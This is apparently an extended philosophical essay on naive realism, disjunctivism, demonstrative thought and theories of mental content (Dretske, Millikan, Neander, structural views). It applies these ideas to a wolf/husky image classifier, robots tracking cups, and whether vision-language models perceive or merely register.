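Like defenders of the representational theory, naive realists reject the Phenomenal Principle, so they do not need a yellow object to explain why the white wall looks yellow under the lamp. Bill Brewer explains such cases by similarity. A white piece of chalk in unusual light can affect the visual system in much the same way as a typical red piece, so it looks red. Likewise, the wall under the lamp affects the visual system much as a yellow wall in daylight would. French and Phillips add that what an experience is like depends on how a person perceives an object,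 including in what lighting, as well as on which object it is.

Hallucinations are harder to explain because there is no wall for the person to be related to. Most naive realists respond by rejecting the Common Kind Claim, the assumption that seeing a wall and hallucinating one are fundamentally the same kind of event. This response is called disjunctivism, and J. M. Hinton proposed an early version in 1973. The name comes from the idea that the most basic description covering both cases is a disjunction: the person is either seeing a wall or hallucinating one. The person may be unable to tell which, but things of different kinds can be hard to tell apart, like a lemon and a lemon-shaped bar of soap.

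### The causal argument and screening off

Howard Robinson's causal argument is meant to show that seeing a white wall and hallucinating one are the same kind of event. The brain state that immediately causes the experience of seeing the wall could also occur with no wall present, and it would then cause a hallucination. If the same kind of immediate cause always produces the same kind of effect, the two experiences must be of the same kind.

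M. G. F. Martin replies that naive realists should reject this principle. An experience that has a wall as a constituent requires a wall as well as a brain state, just as the same driving leads to a crash only if there is a wall in the way.

However, Martin also sees that an opponent can reverse the argument. The hallucination requires only the brain state, which is also present when the person sees a real wall, so the same kind of event occurs during genuine seeing. Seeing may also involve a relation to the wall, but it is unclear what this relation adds, because whatever makes the hallucination seem like seeing a white wall is present in both cases and would be enough by itself. Philosophers say that this shared factor "screens off" the wall from explaining what the experience is like. Similarly, if a vending machine accepts a metal slug because of its size and weight, it accepts a real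 coin for the same reason, and it makes no difference that the coin came from a mint.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin answers that the shared element has no positive nature of its own. A hallucination as of a white wall is simply an event in which the person cannot know through introspection that they are not seeing a white wall. Seeing a white wall trivially has this property too. But the property explains how things seem to the person only because there is a way things seem to someone who really sees a white wall, so it cannot make genuine seeing redundant. Similarly, if we knew only that the machine treats the slug like a coin, we would still need to know why it accepts coins.

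This reply is consistent, but it reverses a natural explanation. Most people would say that someone cannot tell a hallucination from seeing because of what the hallucination is like. Martin says that what it is like consists only in the person's inability to tell. The representational theory seems to me to have a real advantage here, because it keeps the natural explanation by saying that both experiences represent a white wall.

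### Whether perceptual science refutes naive realism

Tyler Burge argued in 2005 that disjunctivism contradicts what scientists know about perception. He compared it to the claim that there are seven planets, which he attributed to Hegel, although French and Phillips point out that Hegel never made that claim.

Different scenes can produce the same proximal stimulus, so the visual system relies on built-in biases to settle on a likely scene. According to Burge's Proximality Principle, the proximal stimulus and the perceiver's psychological and neural condition together determine which perceptual state results, whether or not that state matches anything outside the perceiver. Perceptual psychologists also classify these states by what they represent. Burge concludes that seeing and some hallucinations are the same fundamental kind of state, and that this kind is representational.

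French and Phillips accept the science but deny that it conflicts with naive realism. They distinguish the representational states in visual processing from seeing in the ordinary sense. Seeing is conscious, and nobody can see a wall that is not there. The representational states can occur without a wall, and Burge himself does not offer them as an account of consciousness. Naive realists can therefore say that the brain represents the surroundings to bring about seeing, but that seeing does not consist in this representation.

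They support this with an analogy from John Campbell, who imagines a material that is transparent like glass but so unstable that it needs constant adjustment to the scene behind it. Making the right adjustment might require calculating what is there, yet someone looking through the material would see the scene and not the calculation.

French and Phillips show that the science does not refute naive realism, but they give no reason to believe it. Their reply also implies that a robot's vision system could have the representational states that scientists study without seeing anything in the ordinary sense.

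Evidence of unconscious perception further challenges this division. Zięba (2026), in *Having Things in View*, cites experiments in which people detected within 120 to 150 milliseconds whether a picture showed an animal, while other studies suggest that consciousness takes at least 180 milliseconds to arise. He argues that people may therefore judge what something is before they consciously see it. French and Phillips can call the early stage processing rather than perception. But Zięba asks why anyone should add a special conscious relation if enough processing, in suitable surroundings, already amounts to perceiving. He develops a version of naive realism on which perceiving is a relation to objects and can be unconscious. On such a view, a machine's lack of consciousness would not by itself stop it from perceiving.

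### The argument from imagination

*The Argument from Imagination* (2025) compares how naive realism and the representational theory explain what seeing has in common with other experiences. When someone sees a book, the book seems to be right there, but not when they visualise it or just think about it. The article calls this immediacy. Naive realists explain it by saying that people who see a book are directly acquainted with it. However, they can describe acquaintance only as the relation that makes things seem present in this way. Defenders of the representational theory can just as well posit a special kind of representing that has this effect. Their explanation also covers hallucinations, which can have immediacy without any object.

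Imagination raises a problem for both sides. Visualising a book lacks immediacy, but it presents the book in a concrete, sensory way that a mere thought does not. People can think about a figure that is both triangular and circular, but they can neither see nor visualise one. Experiments also suggest that visualising is similar to seeing. People shown a horizontal and a vertical line of equal length judge the vertical one to be longer, and they make the same mistake to the same degree when they only visualise the lines.

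Naive realists cannot explain this shared sensory character by acquaintance with a book, because visualising a book does not require an actual book. The standard representational theory ties perceptual representing to immediacy, so its defenders need a different kind of representing for imagination. The article proposes a single explanation for both cases, the sensory vehicle theory. It holds that sensations are the vehicles that carry the content of an experience, much as words can carry the content of a thought. On this theory, seeing and visualising are alike because they use similar vehicles.

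The argument therefore favours the content view over naive realism, but it also counts against the standard version of the representational theory, because if sensations carry the content, the content does not explain the experience's sensory character. Naive realists can reply that seeing and visualising are alike for different reasons, which would make their theory less economical but not false.

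### Campbell's argument about "that cup"

Naive realism might still be the best explanation of how people can think about particular objects. Campbell (2002) argues in *Reference and Consciousness* that this ability depends on conscious attention.

His argument concerns demonstrative thought, the kind people express with "this" or "that" when they perceive something. Smithies (2011), in *What Is the Role of Consciousness in Demonstrative Thought?*, imagines being blindfolded and surrounded by white mugs. He could point at random and say "That mug is white", but he would be thinking of the mug only by description, as the one he was pointing at. If he took off the blindfold and looked, he could think about the mug itself.

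Applied to a cup, Campbell's argument runs as follows.

1. To understand "that cup", a person must know which cup the words refer to.
2. This knowledge is what causes and justifies the person's ways of checking claims about the cup and acting on them.
3. Conscious attention to the cup is what causes and justifies these ways of checking and acting.
4. So conscious attention to the cup provides the knowledge of which cup the words refer to.
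5. Nothing else could provide it.
6. So understanding "that cup" requires conscious attention to the cup.

Campbell supports the first premise with the example of a crowded dinner table. If you mention "that woman" to him and he cannot visually single her out, he does not yet know which woman you mean.

For the third premise, Campbell argues that conscious attention sets the target for unconscious processing. Suppose someone wants to know whether a dot lies inside a closed curve. On Shimon Ullman's account, the visual system spreads a kind of colouring outwards from the dot until it meets a boundary. This process needs a starting point, and Campbell thinks conscious attention to the dot provides it. The rest can happen without consciousness. *Reference and Attention* (Kelly 2004) describes a patient, D. F., who lost the ability to see shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. When someone asks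 her to pick up a mug, she still opens her hand to the right width.

Naive realism comes in at the fifth premise. Campbell argues that people think of a cup as a thing whose nature explains why they can grasp it, and not only as a set of opportunities for action. He thinks they can think of it this way because conscious experience relates them to the cup itself. Someone without the experience might reach for the cup successfully but would not know why the reaching worked.

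Smithies replies that an experience could also represent a cup as a thing of this sort, so even if consciousness is necessary, naive realism may not be. Siegel, in *The uneasy heirs of acquaintance*, likewise gives experience a role in demonstrative thought without making the object part of the experience. Someone looking at an iguana that blends into a shrub cannot think about it as "that iguana", because the experience does not separate it from its surroundings. But an experience can separate an object from its surroundings without having that particular object as a part.

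### Testing the argument on blindsight

Blindsight seems to be good evidence for Campbell's view. One patient, D. B., could point to flashes in the part of his visual field where he said he saw nothing. He also guessed the orientation of lines there well above chance, and was surprised by how well he had done. Patients like him do not spontaneously identify things in the blind area. They answer when an experimenter asks them to choose, so they may be thinking of each thing only as "whatever the experimenter is asking about".

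But these patients lack both conscious experience and the ability to freely use the visual information to reason, speak and act, so we cannot tell which of the two they would need for demonstrative thought. Phillips has even argued that some of them may have weak conscious vision they are reluctant to report.

Ned Block's imaginary "super-blindsighter" has no conscious experience of things in the blind area but can use information about them without prompting. Campbell describes a similar case at the dinner table. He still sees only a "sea of faces", but he can now point to the woman you mean and guess reliably what she is wearing. He thinks that in an ordinary sense he still does not know who she is.

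Kelly is less sure. He imagines a blindsighted man whose nurses give him feedback on his guesses for years, until he trusts them as other people trust their eyes. Kelly thinks we might say this man knows which object he is detecting. I find this at least as plausible as Campbell's verdict. Someone who can point to the right woman, follow her across the room and answer questions about her knows which woman you mean in most of the ways that matter. Campbell needs a reason to think that the missing experience affects understanding itself, and not just what understanding is like.

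### Two identical cups and a robot

Suppose two identical white cups are side by side on a table, and someone points at one and says "that cup". The description "the white cup" fits both. A person could tell them apart by location, but Gareth Evans observed that people often pick out an exact place by seeing what is there. In his example, someone looking at pills spilled on a table can single out the place of one pill only by singling out the pill. Attention to the cup therefore singles it out, which a description may not do.

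Kelly uses identical mugs to argue that conscious attention is not sufficient either. A person seems to see a mug straight ahead, and there is one there, but mirrors redirect the light so that what reaches their eyes comes from an identical mug behind them. However hard they attend, they cannot tell which mug they are seeing. This is a good objection if knowing which mug is meant requires ruling out such tricks. Campbell could reasonably deny that it does, since people usually know which mug they are looking at without checking for mirrors.

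Now suppose the person is talking to a robot, and somebody swaps the cups while its camera is pointing at them. The robot will take the wrong cup if it stored only the description "the cup on the left", but if it has a state that follows the original cup, it can reach for the right one even though the cups look the same. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that early human vision contains a few "visual indexes" that work like this, following objects without representing their locations or other properties. Smithies points out that if unconscious indexes of this kind are even possible, a direct link to an object does not seem to require consciousness.

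If Campbell is right, an unconscious robot that always picked up the correct cup would still not understand "that cup" as people do. However, an instruction can also specify which object is meant in other ways, such as by a description.

Smithies agrees that consciousness is necessary, and I think his argument for it is better. To have a demonstrative concept of a cup, he says, someone must have information that justifies beliefs about it immediately, without support from their other beliefs. He argues that only conscious experience provides such information. Early stages of vision, for example, can represent edges well or badly, but they can't be justified or unjustified in doing so. The same might be true of the states that guide a robot's gripper. Smithies can also answer Kelly, because the trained blindsighted man's justification depends on his record of good guesses and so is not immediate.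 However, philosophers who think a reliable process is enough to justify a belief will deny that consciousness is needed.

The best argument on the other side is that unconscious attention can select an object. Something must select the right object for a super-blindsighter, or their success would be a mystery, and by assumption it is not conscious experience. Barkasi, in *The Role of Experience in Demonstrative Thought*, argues that human experience helps by supplying information for directing attention. For instance, people can easily shift attention to a nearby dot, but find it harder to pick out one of several dots at the edge of vision, where their experience is less precise. Barkasi thinks something other than experience could supply this information, and it is hard to see why a machine could not have such a source.

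This second argument seems stronger for grounded understanding in the working sense, which does not require phenomenal character. It does not show that any existing machine has such states. Many language models and vision-language models have a component called "attention", which gives some vectors more influence than others when the model updates its internal states. That component could give weight to both cups, or to the word "cup", without selecting the cup the speaker means. A robot would need a state that stays connected to that cup when the cup moves, and that guides both the robot's reaching and what it says about the cup.

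## What makes an inner state about one thing and not another

A robot that keeps track of a cup needs an inner state about the cup, not the light reaching its camera. Philosophers have mostly studied what makes a state about one thing and not another in simpler cases. Their favourite example is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark things that move past its eyes. It usually catches a fly this way, but it will also snap at a lead pellet, and the same kind of signal in its visual system triggers the tongue in both cases. If that signal represents a fly, it is wrong about the pellet, but if it represents something small, dark and moving, it is right.

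An account of content has to explain how a state can be wrong, because a state that could never be wrong would have no real accuracy conditions. The most obvious account, that a state represents whatever causes it, cannot explain this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and falsely believes that a cat is there. Because a fox caused her belief, the account implies that beliefs of this kind are about cats or small foxes, which makes hers true. Anything that could cause a mistaken belief is counted as part of what the belief is about, so no belief is ever mistaken. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the state gets the content "cat or small fox" instead of "cat".

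The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. In an example from an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Mick talks about his childhood dog, which reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Scott's thought is about the cat, even though talk about a dog caused it.

A second difficulty, the distality problem, is that every perceptual state has a chain of causes. The fly reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern causes the signal. An account of content has to explain why the signal represents something in the pond and not the pattern on the retina. People clearly do represent distal objects, since someone who sees a chair across the room can walk over and sit on it.

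### Informational theories

Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings about a tree's age. Informational theories try to explain content in terms of connections like these. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) defines the connection as follows.

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and the receiver's background knowledge k, but less than 1 given k alone.

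Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes this certain and k alone does not. The connection must also be a lawful regularity, not a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature of a room down the street, even if both are at 72°F, because its reading would be the same if the other room were colder.

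Dretske gives three reasons for the strict requirement of certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a thing is red (0.91) and the information that it is round (0.91), but not that it is both, since the probability of both might be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost as one signal passed it on to another. If the probability of B given C is 0.91 and the probability of A given B is 0.91, the probability of A given C may be only about 0.83. Dretske thinks a copy of a copy should still carry the original information, which he calls the xerox principle. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would separate information from knowledge. For example, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

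Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks the requirement is a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's plan. Dretske himself softens the requirement by holding background conditions fixed. For example, a voltmeter's spring could break, but if the instrument is in good order, he treats the probability of this as zero when working out what the needle indicates.

The definition does not allow for misrepresentation. If the frog's signal makes it certain that there is a fly, then there is a fly. If the signal also occurs when pellets go by, it does not make a fly certain, so it never carried the information that there was one. At most it carried the information that there was a fly or a pellet, which is true in both cases. Dretske accepts that information cannot be false, and compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. The definition does not solve the problem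 of distality either. By the xerox principle, a signal that carries information about the fly by way of light and the retina carries information about all three, and nothing so far singles out the fly as what the signal represents.

Dretske therefore adds a further condition for belief, that a state must have the role of carrying certain information. Blue ink on a map means water even where the map-maker has made a mistake, because people have given blue ink the role of carrying information about water. Brain states acquire such roles through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's answers until some state in the child's head responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", this state has occurred without a bird, and the child has a false belief.

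Dretske also considers how to separate properties that always go together. All water contains oxygen, so the samples a child learns to recognise as water also carry the information that oxygen is present. To find out which of the two the child has learned to respond to, he suggests testing the child on things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust and air.

This is a good test, but the appeal to learning has a weakness. The state carries the information that there is a bird only if it never occurs without a bird during the lessons, and children make many mistakes while learning. Even if a particular child made none, an aeroplane might have set off the same state if one had appeared on the last day, so it is unclear why the state's content was "bird" and not "bird or aeroplane" all along. The frog raises a further difficulty because no one teaches it to respond to flies.

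### Teleosemantics

Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on what a state was selected, by evolution or learning, to do. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood and not of making a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. Functions allow for error because a state can fail to indicate what it is supposed to indicate and still have that function, just as a damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping.

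Evolutionary functions do not immediately show what is represented by the signal that makes a frog snap at flies. Fodor objected that if all the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond are flies, evolution could not have selected a fly detector over a detector of small, dark, moving things, since both would make the frog snap at the same moments. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping also occur together, but only pumping explains why there are hearts. Selection does depend on causes, but ancestral frogs survived both because they responded to small, dark, moving things and because these things were food. A theory has to specify which part of this history determines what the signal represents.

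Ruth Millikan bases the content of a representation on what its consumer needs. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The splash represents danger because diving helped beavers survive in the past only when danger was nearby. Splashes could still represent danger if many were false alarms, as long as enough were right for the habit of diving to help beavers survive. This is an advantage over a theory that requires certainty.

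In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that shoot out the tongue. These mechanisms fed ancestral frogs, and so helped them survive, only when there was food where the tongue landed. The signal therefore represents that there is frog food at a certain place and time. A frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food, while a frog that snaps at an edible beetle does not misrepresent anything. Millikan's theory also seems to deal with distality, because the frogs were fed by the food and not by the pattern on their retinas. However, a frog cannot catch a fly unless light from the fly reaches its eye, so a critic can ask why the light is not part of what the consumer needs.

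A related worry is that the content will become absurdly specific. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy one with a crow nearby, so the signal might seem to represent uninfected food with no crow around. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing states with that content only if something reaching the frog's eyes carried information about infections and crows, and that nothing does.

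Karen Neander builds her theory around what the visual system responds to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but cannot respond to nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected it for doing so. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it is accurate whether the frog sees a fly or a pellet. Neander's theory still allows for misrepresentation, as when frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

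Neander solves the distality problem with a condition in two parts. A state R of a perceptual system represents a distal feature C, and not a proximal one, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the proximal feature, this was because responding to the proximal feature was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

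A frog responds to small, dark, moving things by responding to patterns on its retina, not the other way around. This asymmetry gives its visual signal distal content, meaning that the signal is about the things themselves rather than the retinal patterns.

Dretske's own solution was that an animal represents a distal thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of proximal stimuli could be what the animal's state is about. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, by which time the list is complete. The same objection would apply to a machine if its developers fix its weights at the end of training. Neander's solution avoids this objection because it does not depend on further learning.

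Paul Pietroski invented a case that shows how much Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction, whereas on Neander's theory it represents red. Pietroski remarks that these kimu would also approach a red flag planted in the middle of a crowd of snorf.

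The flag makes Neander's answer more plausible as an account of what the kimu see. Millikan can fairly ask how a tortoise could represent something as food, given that nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. But the tortoise might work out from what it sees that a thing is food, or learn that it is, without its visual system representing it as food. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of Neander's 2017 book, notes that she also draws on scientists' explanations of how toads hunt, which describe how the toad's brain extracts visible features from the pattern on its retina.

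Some doubt that these explanations favour a single content, or that they need functions at all. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, compares Neander's theory with one on which a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with. On Neander's theory, certain cells in a toad's brain represent that something is worm-like. On the alternative, they represent both that it is worm-like and that it is prey. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* questions whether functions of Neander's kind play any part in scientists' explanations, and Burge rejects function-based accounts of perceptual content. David Papineau thinks that in animals as simple as frogs there may be no fact about which content is correct. This is easier to accept for a frog than for a person, who can believe that something is small, dark and moving while doubting that it is food.

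### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical beings can differ in what they think, or in whether they think at all. Donald Davidson described such a case in 1987, and Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (2014) starts from it. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference.

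Davidson thought that Swampman's words would mean nothing and that he would have no thoughts, because Swampman had never encountered any of the things he seemed to recognise. Teleosemantics also implies this conclusion, because nothing ever selected Swampman's brain states for anything. Many people find this hard to believe, because Swampman would avoid puddles, answer questions and make his friends laugh.

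Dretske tried to weaken this intuition with a story about his old Toyota Tercel. A freak storm in a junkyard throws together a replica of the car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in its "tank". Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so there is nothing it fails to do, though we might want to say it is broken. If our intuition misleads us about the car, it may also mislead us about Swampman.

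Another reply is that intuitions are a poor guide to the nature of things. Before people knew that water was H₂O, they might have mistakenly called a different liquid "water" if it looked and tasted the same. Likewise, representation might turn out to be a historical kind, as species are, in which case Swampman would only resemble a thinker. Richmond argues in *What really lives in the swamp* that Swampman is more useful to cognitive science as an illustration than as a counterexample.

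The junkyard story shows that an accidental object has no functions, but not that content requires functions, which is what the objection disputes. Consciousness makes Swampman harder to dismiss than the car. If what someone experiences depends only on the present state of their body, Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson had. When he faces a ripe tomato, it seems to him that he sees something red, and it is difficult to deny that this state has content. Dretske can avoid the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious, but few people will find that easier to accept.

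The objection matters less for existing machines. The machine equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained network. Real networks are either trained or copied from networks that were trained. Swampman is not a copy in this sense, because he resembles Davidson only by accident. Also, if learning is a kind of selection, Swampman would start to acquire contents as soon as he learned from his mistakes.

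### Structural theories

A flat paper street map resembles a town because distances between marks on the map correspond to distances between places. Structural theories apply this idea to inner states, holding that a set of states represents a set of things if relations among the states mirror relations among the things. More exactly, they require a mapping f from states to things such that whenever states x and y stand in relation R, f(x) and f(y) stand in a corresponding relation S. If the mapping pairs states and things one to one and also preserves relations in reverse, it is an isomorphism. One example of a structural theory is David Rosenthal's view, which Berger also defends, that a state represents red because of its place among a person's other colour states.

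The main objection is that such mappings are too easy to find. Distances on a map of a town match those in the town, but they match those in a mirror image of the town equally well. The height of a column of mercury corresponds to temperature, and it might also correspond to the order in which a family's children were born. If a relation R holds among a hundred inner states, we can pair those states with any hundred objects and define S as the relation that holds between two objects exactly when R holds between their states, so the structures match by definition. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, concede that structure alone may leave open which of several matching networks of properties a state refers to.

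A structural theorist can reply that the mapping must be one that the system exploits. For example, a honeybee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance in the hive, and the direction and length of its waggling run correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees set the direction and length of their flight accordingly. We could define countless other mappings from dances to places, but bees that flew to those places would not have found the nectar. The theory requires relations that explain how the bees find food, rather than ones we invent after the fact.

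This answers the objection convincingly, but it reintroduces the consumer. Millikan's own theory also includes structure, since it requires representations to correspond to the world in a systematic way that their consumers depend on. The answer also leaves open whether "exploits" refers to what a system does now or to what selection shaped it to do. If it refers to what the system does now, Swampman can have representations, but we need another way to say when the mapping has failed. A bee that flies to an empty field after a misleading dance has still used the dance, and it is natural to call the dance inaccurate because dances are supposed to lead to nectar.

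Structure helps explain how the frog represents location, which the other theories tend to leave in the background. Signals in different places in the frog's visual system correspond to things in different places in front of it, and the tongue goes to the corresponding spot. This explains why a signal represents food, or something small and dark, as being on the left rather than the right. Structure does not help decide between the fly and the pellet, since either could be on the left.

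### Wolf, snow or pixels

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, trained a simple statistical model to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, using features that a larger Google network had already learned to extract. They trained it on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, the model labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

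Researchers deliberately made a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students said they trusted it. They then showed the students which patches of each photograph had contributed most to the answer, which they had found by hiding different parts of the picture and recording how the answer changed. After seeing the patches, only 3 students still trusted the classifier.

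Call the state that leads to the answer "wolf" W. It could represent a wolf, snow, or just a pattern of pixels.

On Dretske's original theory, the training period fixes the content. If the classifier labeled every training photograph correctly, W occurred only with wolves during training, so P(wolf | W) was 1. But P(snow | W) was also 1, and so was the probability of pale pixels in the lower part of the picture given W. Dretske's test with rust and air can rule out some of these candidates. W also occurred for a later photograph of a husky in snow, so the classifier had not become sensitive to wolves. Since other light backgrounds also produced W, even "snow" is probably too specific.

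To apply teleosemantics, we have to decide whether training counts as selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it does for language models, because training keeps weight settings that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that increase fitness. Training does not try out random changes as mutation does, but they do not think this matters, and the same reasoning would apply to the classifier. During training, an algorithm compared the classifier's answers with labels that depended on which animal was in the photograph. Because W reduced error when the animal was a wolf, a theory like Millikan's suggests that W represents a wolf, which makes it false when a husky stands in snow. On a theory like Neander's, training could favour only a sensitivity the classifier had, which was a sensitivity to pale ground. W is then accurate about the husky's surroundings, and the mistake occurs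 when the classifier answers "wolf". The two theories disagree in the same way about the frog and the pellet.

Teleosemantics is supposed to explain how a state can have content without relying on anyone's thoughts, so it shouldn't settle the matter by appealing to what the researchers intended. They wanted the classifier to respond to snow, but if that is why W represents snow, then W has its content only because of what some people had in mind, as blue ink on a map does.

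Neander's solution to the distality problem is also harder to apply here. Her condition favours snow over pixels only if responding to the pixels was useful as a means of responding to snow. But if someone had painted white patches onto the photographs labelled "wolf", responding to those patches would have reduced the training error just as well. The pixels were useful because they correlated with the label, which is some reason to say that W represents a pattern of pixels, or that it has no determinate content.

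Structural theories give little basis for saying what the classifier's score is about. The classifier gives each photograph a score, and the order of the scores may roughly match how much white there is in the lower part of the picture, but it may also match how cold it was that day. The system uses the score only to output "wolf" when it is high enough, and this use does not favour one mapping over another. A network would be a better candidate for representing the animals if it placed wolves close to coyotes and far from cats, whatever the background, and used these relations to answer questions about them.

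Researchers can settle some of these choices by experiment. They could replace the wolf with a husky and leave the snow, to test whether W depends on the wolf or the snow. They could replace the snow with white sand, to test whether W depends on snow or just pale ground. They could also photograph the snow at dusk, when it produces blue-grey pixels. If W still occurred at dusk but not with white sand, it would be much more plausible that W represents snow and not a pattern of pixels.

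Researchers should also check that the classifier uses the information they find. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a test of this kind for a language model that has read "I ate these". Researchers change the internal state that seems to mark "these" as plural and see whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples" as the next word. For the classifier, they could weaken the internal features that respond to whiteness and see whether its answer changes from "wolf" to "husky". *Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, summarises a paper by Krakauer and Ramsey, who similarly think that neuroscientists' evidence for a representation in the brain should depend on how later processing uses it.

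Millikan and Neander could agree about everything the classifier responds to and still disagree about whether W's content depends on what W responds to or on its function, so no experiment of this sort can decide between them. Grounded understanding requires a state to respond to the thing it has the function of marking. Even if W has the function of marking wolves, it would not help anyone find a wolf in a summer forest.

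Further training could bring the two theories' answers closer together. If the researchers added many correctly labelled photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow, a state that responded to snow would increase the error, so training would favour one that responded to the animals. On a theory like Millikan's, the new state would represent wolves, as W did. On a theory like Neander's, it would represent at least a wolf-like appearance, and a husky in the snow would no longer set it off.

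## The difference between perceiving and registering, tested on vision-language models

The classifier that mistook huskies for wolves had an inner state that tracked the pale pixels in a photograph, regardless of which animal was in it. Tyler Burge would call this registering stimulation rather than perceiving. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he gives a criterion for distinguishing the two, and researchers can test whether vision-language models meet a similar one.

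### Burge's criterion

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks psychologists have discovered a real boundary between responding to light, as amoebas do, and seeing, as people do, although he accepts that there is a continuum of anatomy between the two. Biologists can explain an amoeba's movement by describing the light that strikes it and the purpose its response serves. To explain why a tilted plate looks round to someone, psychologists also have to say what the person's visual state represents and whether it is accurate.

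Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, says that registering states correlate with features of the environment and have the function of doing so, but that accuracy conditions are not part of their nature. Saying that the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature, accurately or inaccurately, would do no harm, but it would not help to explain why the strip bends and turns on the heating.

Burge's criterion for perceiving is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same while the stimulation it causes varies. As people walk around a square table, the shape of its image on their retinas changes, but they still see the table as square. Burge says that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. According to Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, the human sense of smell has no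 constancies on Burge's account, so it only registers chemicals.

Frogs, on the other hand, seem to pass. Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* quotes a summary of experiments in which frogs usually ignored small spots on the retina from large, distant objects but snapped at large spots from small, nearby ones. Earlier researchers had thought that certain cells in a frog's eye made it snap at any small, dark spot moving across the retina. A signal that follows an object's real size is hard to interpret as being about the pattern on the retina, so constancy also helps with the distality problem.

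### How a prior settles an ambiguous image

Constancy is difficult to achieve because many different scenes can produce the same image. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. Suppose that someone 1.8 m tall is standing 10 m away. If the viewer's eye is level with the middle of the person's body, the person takes up a visual angle of

θ = 2 × arctan(height ÷ (2 × distance)) = 2 × arctan(1.8 ÷ 20) ≈ 10.3°.

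A statue 3.6 m tall at 20 m gives the same angle, 2 × arctan(3.6 ÷ 40), and so does a child 0.9 m tall at 5 m. The angle determines only the ratio of height to distance, which is 0.18 in all three cases.

A visual system can still reach a definite answer if some scenes are more likely than others. Bayes' rule gives the odds of two scenes, A and B, after an image has arrived:

P(A | image) ÷ P(B | image) = [P(image | A) ÷ P(image | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)].

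Let A be the person at 10 m and B the statue at 20 m. Both are equally likely to produce the image, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the result equals the second, the prior odds. Suppose both distances are equally common and there are 9,999 figures of about 1.8 m for every 3.6 m figure. The odds are then 9,999 to 1 in favour of the person, a probability of 0.9999.

Now suppose the viewer is in fog and the figure really is the statue. The image and the prior are the same, so the calculation gives the same answer. The viewer seems to see a person of ordinary height 10 m away, an illusion produced by the assumption that usually makes vision accurate.

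Further evidence can correct the mistake if it is strong enough. If the fog thins and the viewer sees ground texture that is 100 times more likely with the figure at 20 m, the odds still favour the person by about 100 to 1. If the texture is 100,000 times more likely with the figure at that distance, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of the statue.

The psychologist Alan Gilchrist's theory of how people see shades of grey includes one such assumption, that the brightest surface in view is white. The light reaching the eye from a surface depends on both the surface's shade and the lighting, and the assumption helps to separate the two. But because of it, a grey sheet of paper can look white if everything around it is darker.

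Burge thinks the visual system works in accordance with such rules without containing them or reasoning from them, much as planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without representing them. A neural network could therefore have a perceptual constancy even if nobody could find an explicit prior over heights in its weights.

### Accuracy and biological function

Teleosemantics also appeals to a state's function to explain how the state can be wrong. Burge thinks this confuses being inaccurate with failing to be useful. A fast, inaccurate sense can serve an animal better than a slow, accurate one. In one of his examples, an animal's predator detectors go off too often, but the extra running makes the animal stronger and more agile, so the false alarms increase its chances of survival.

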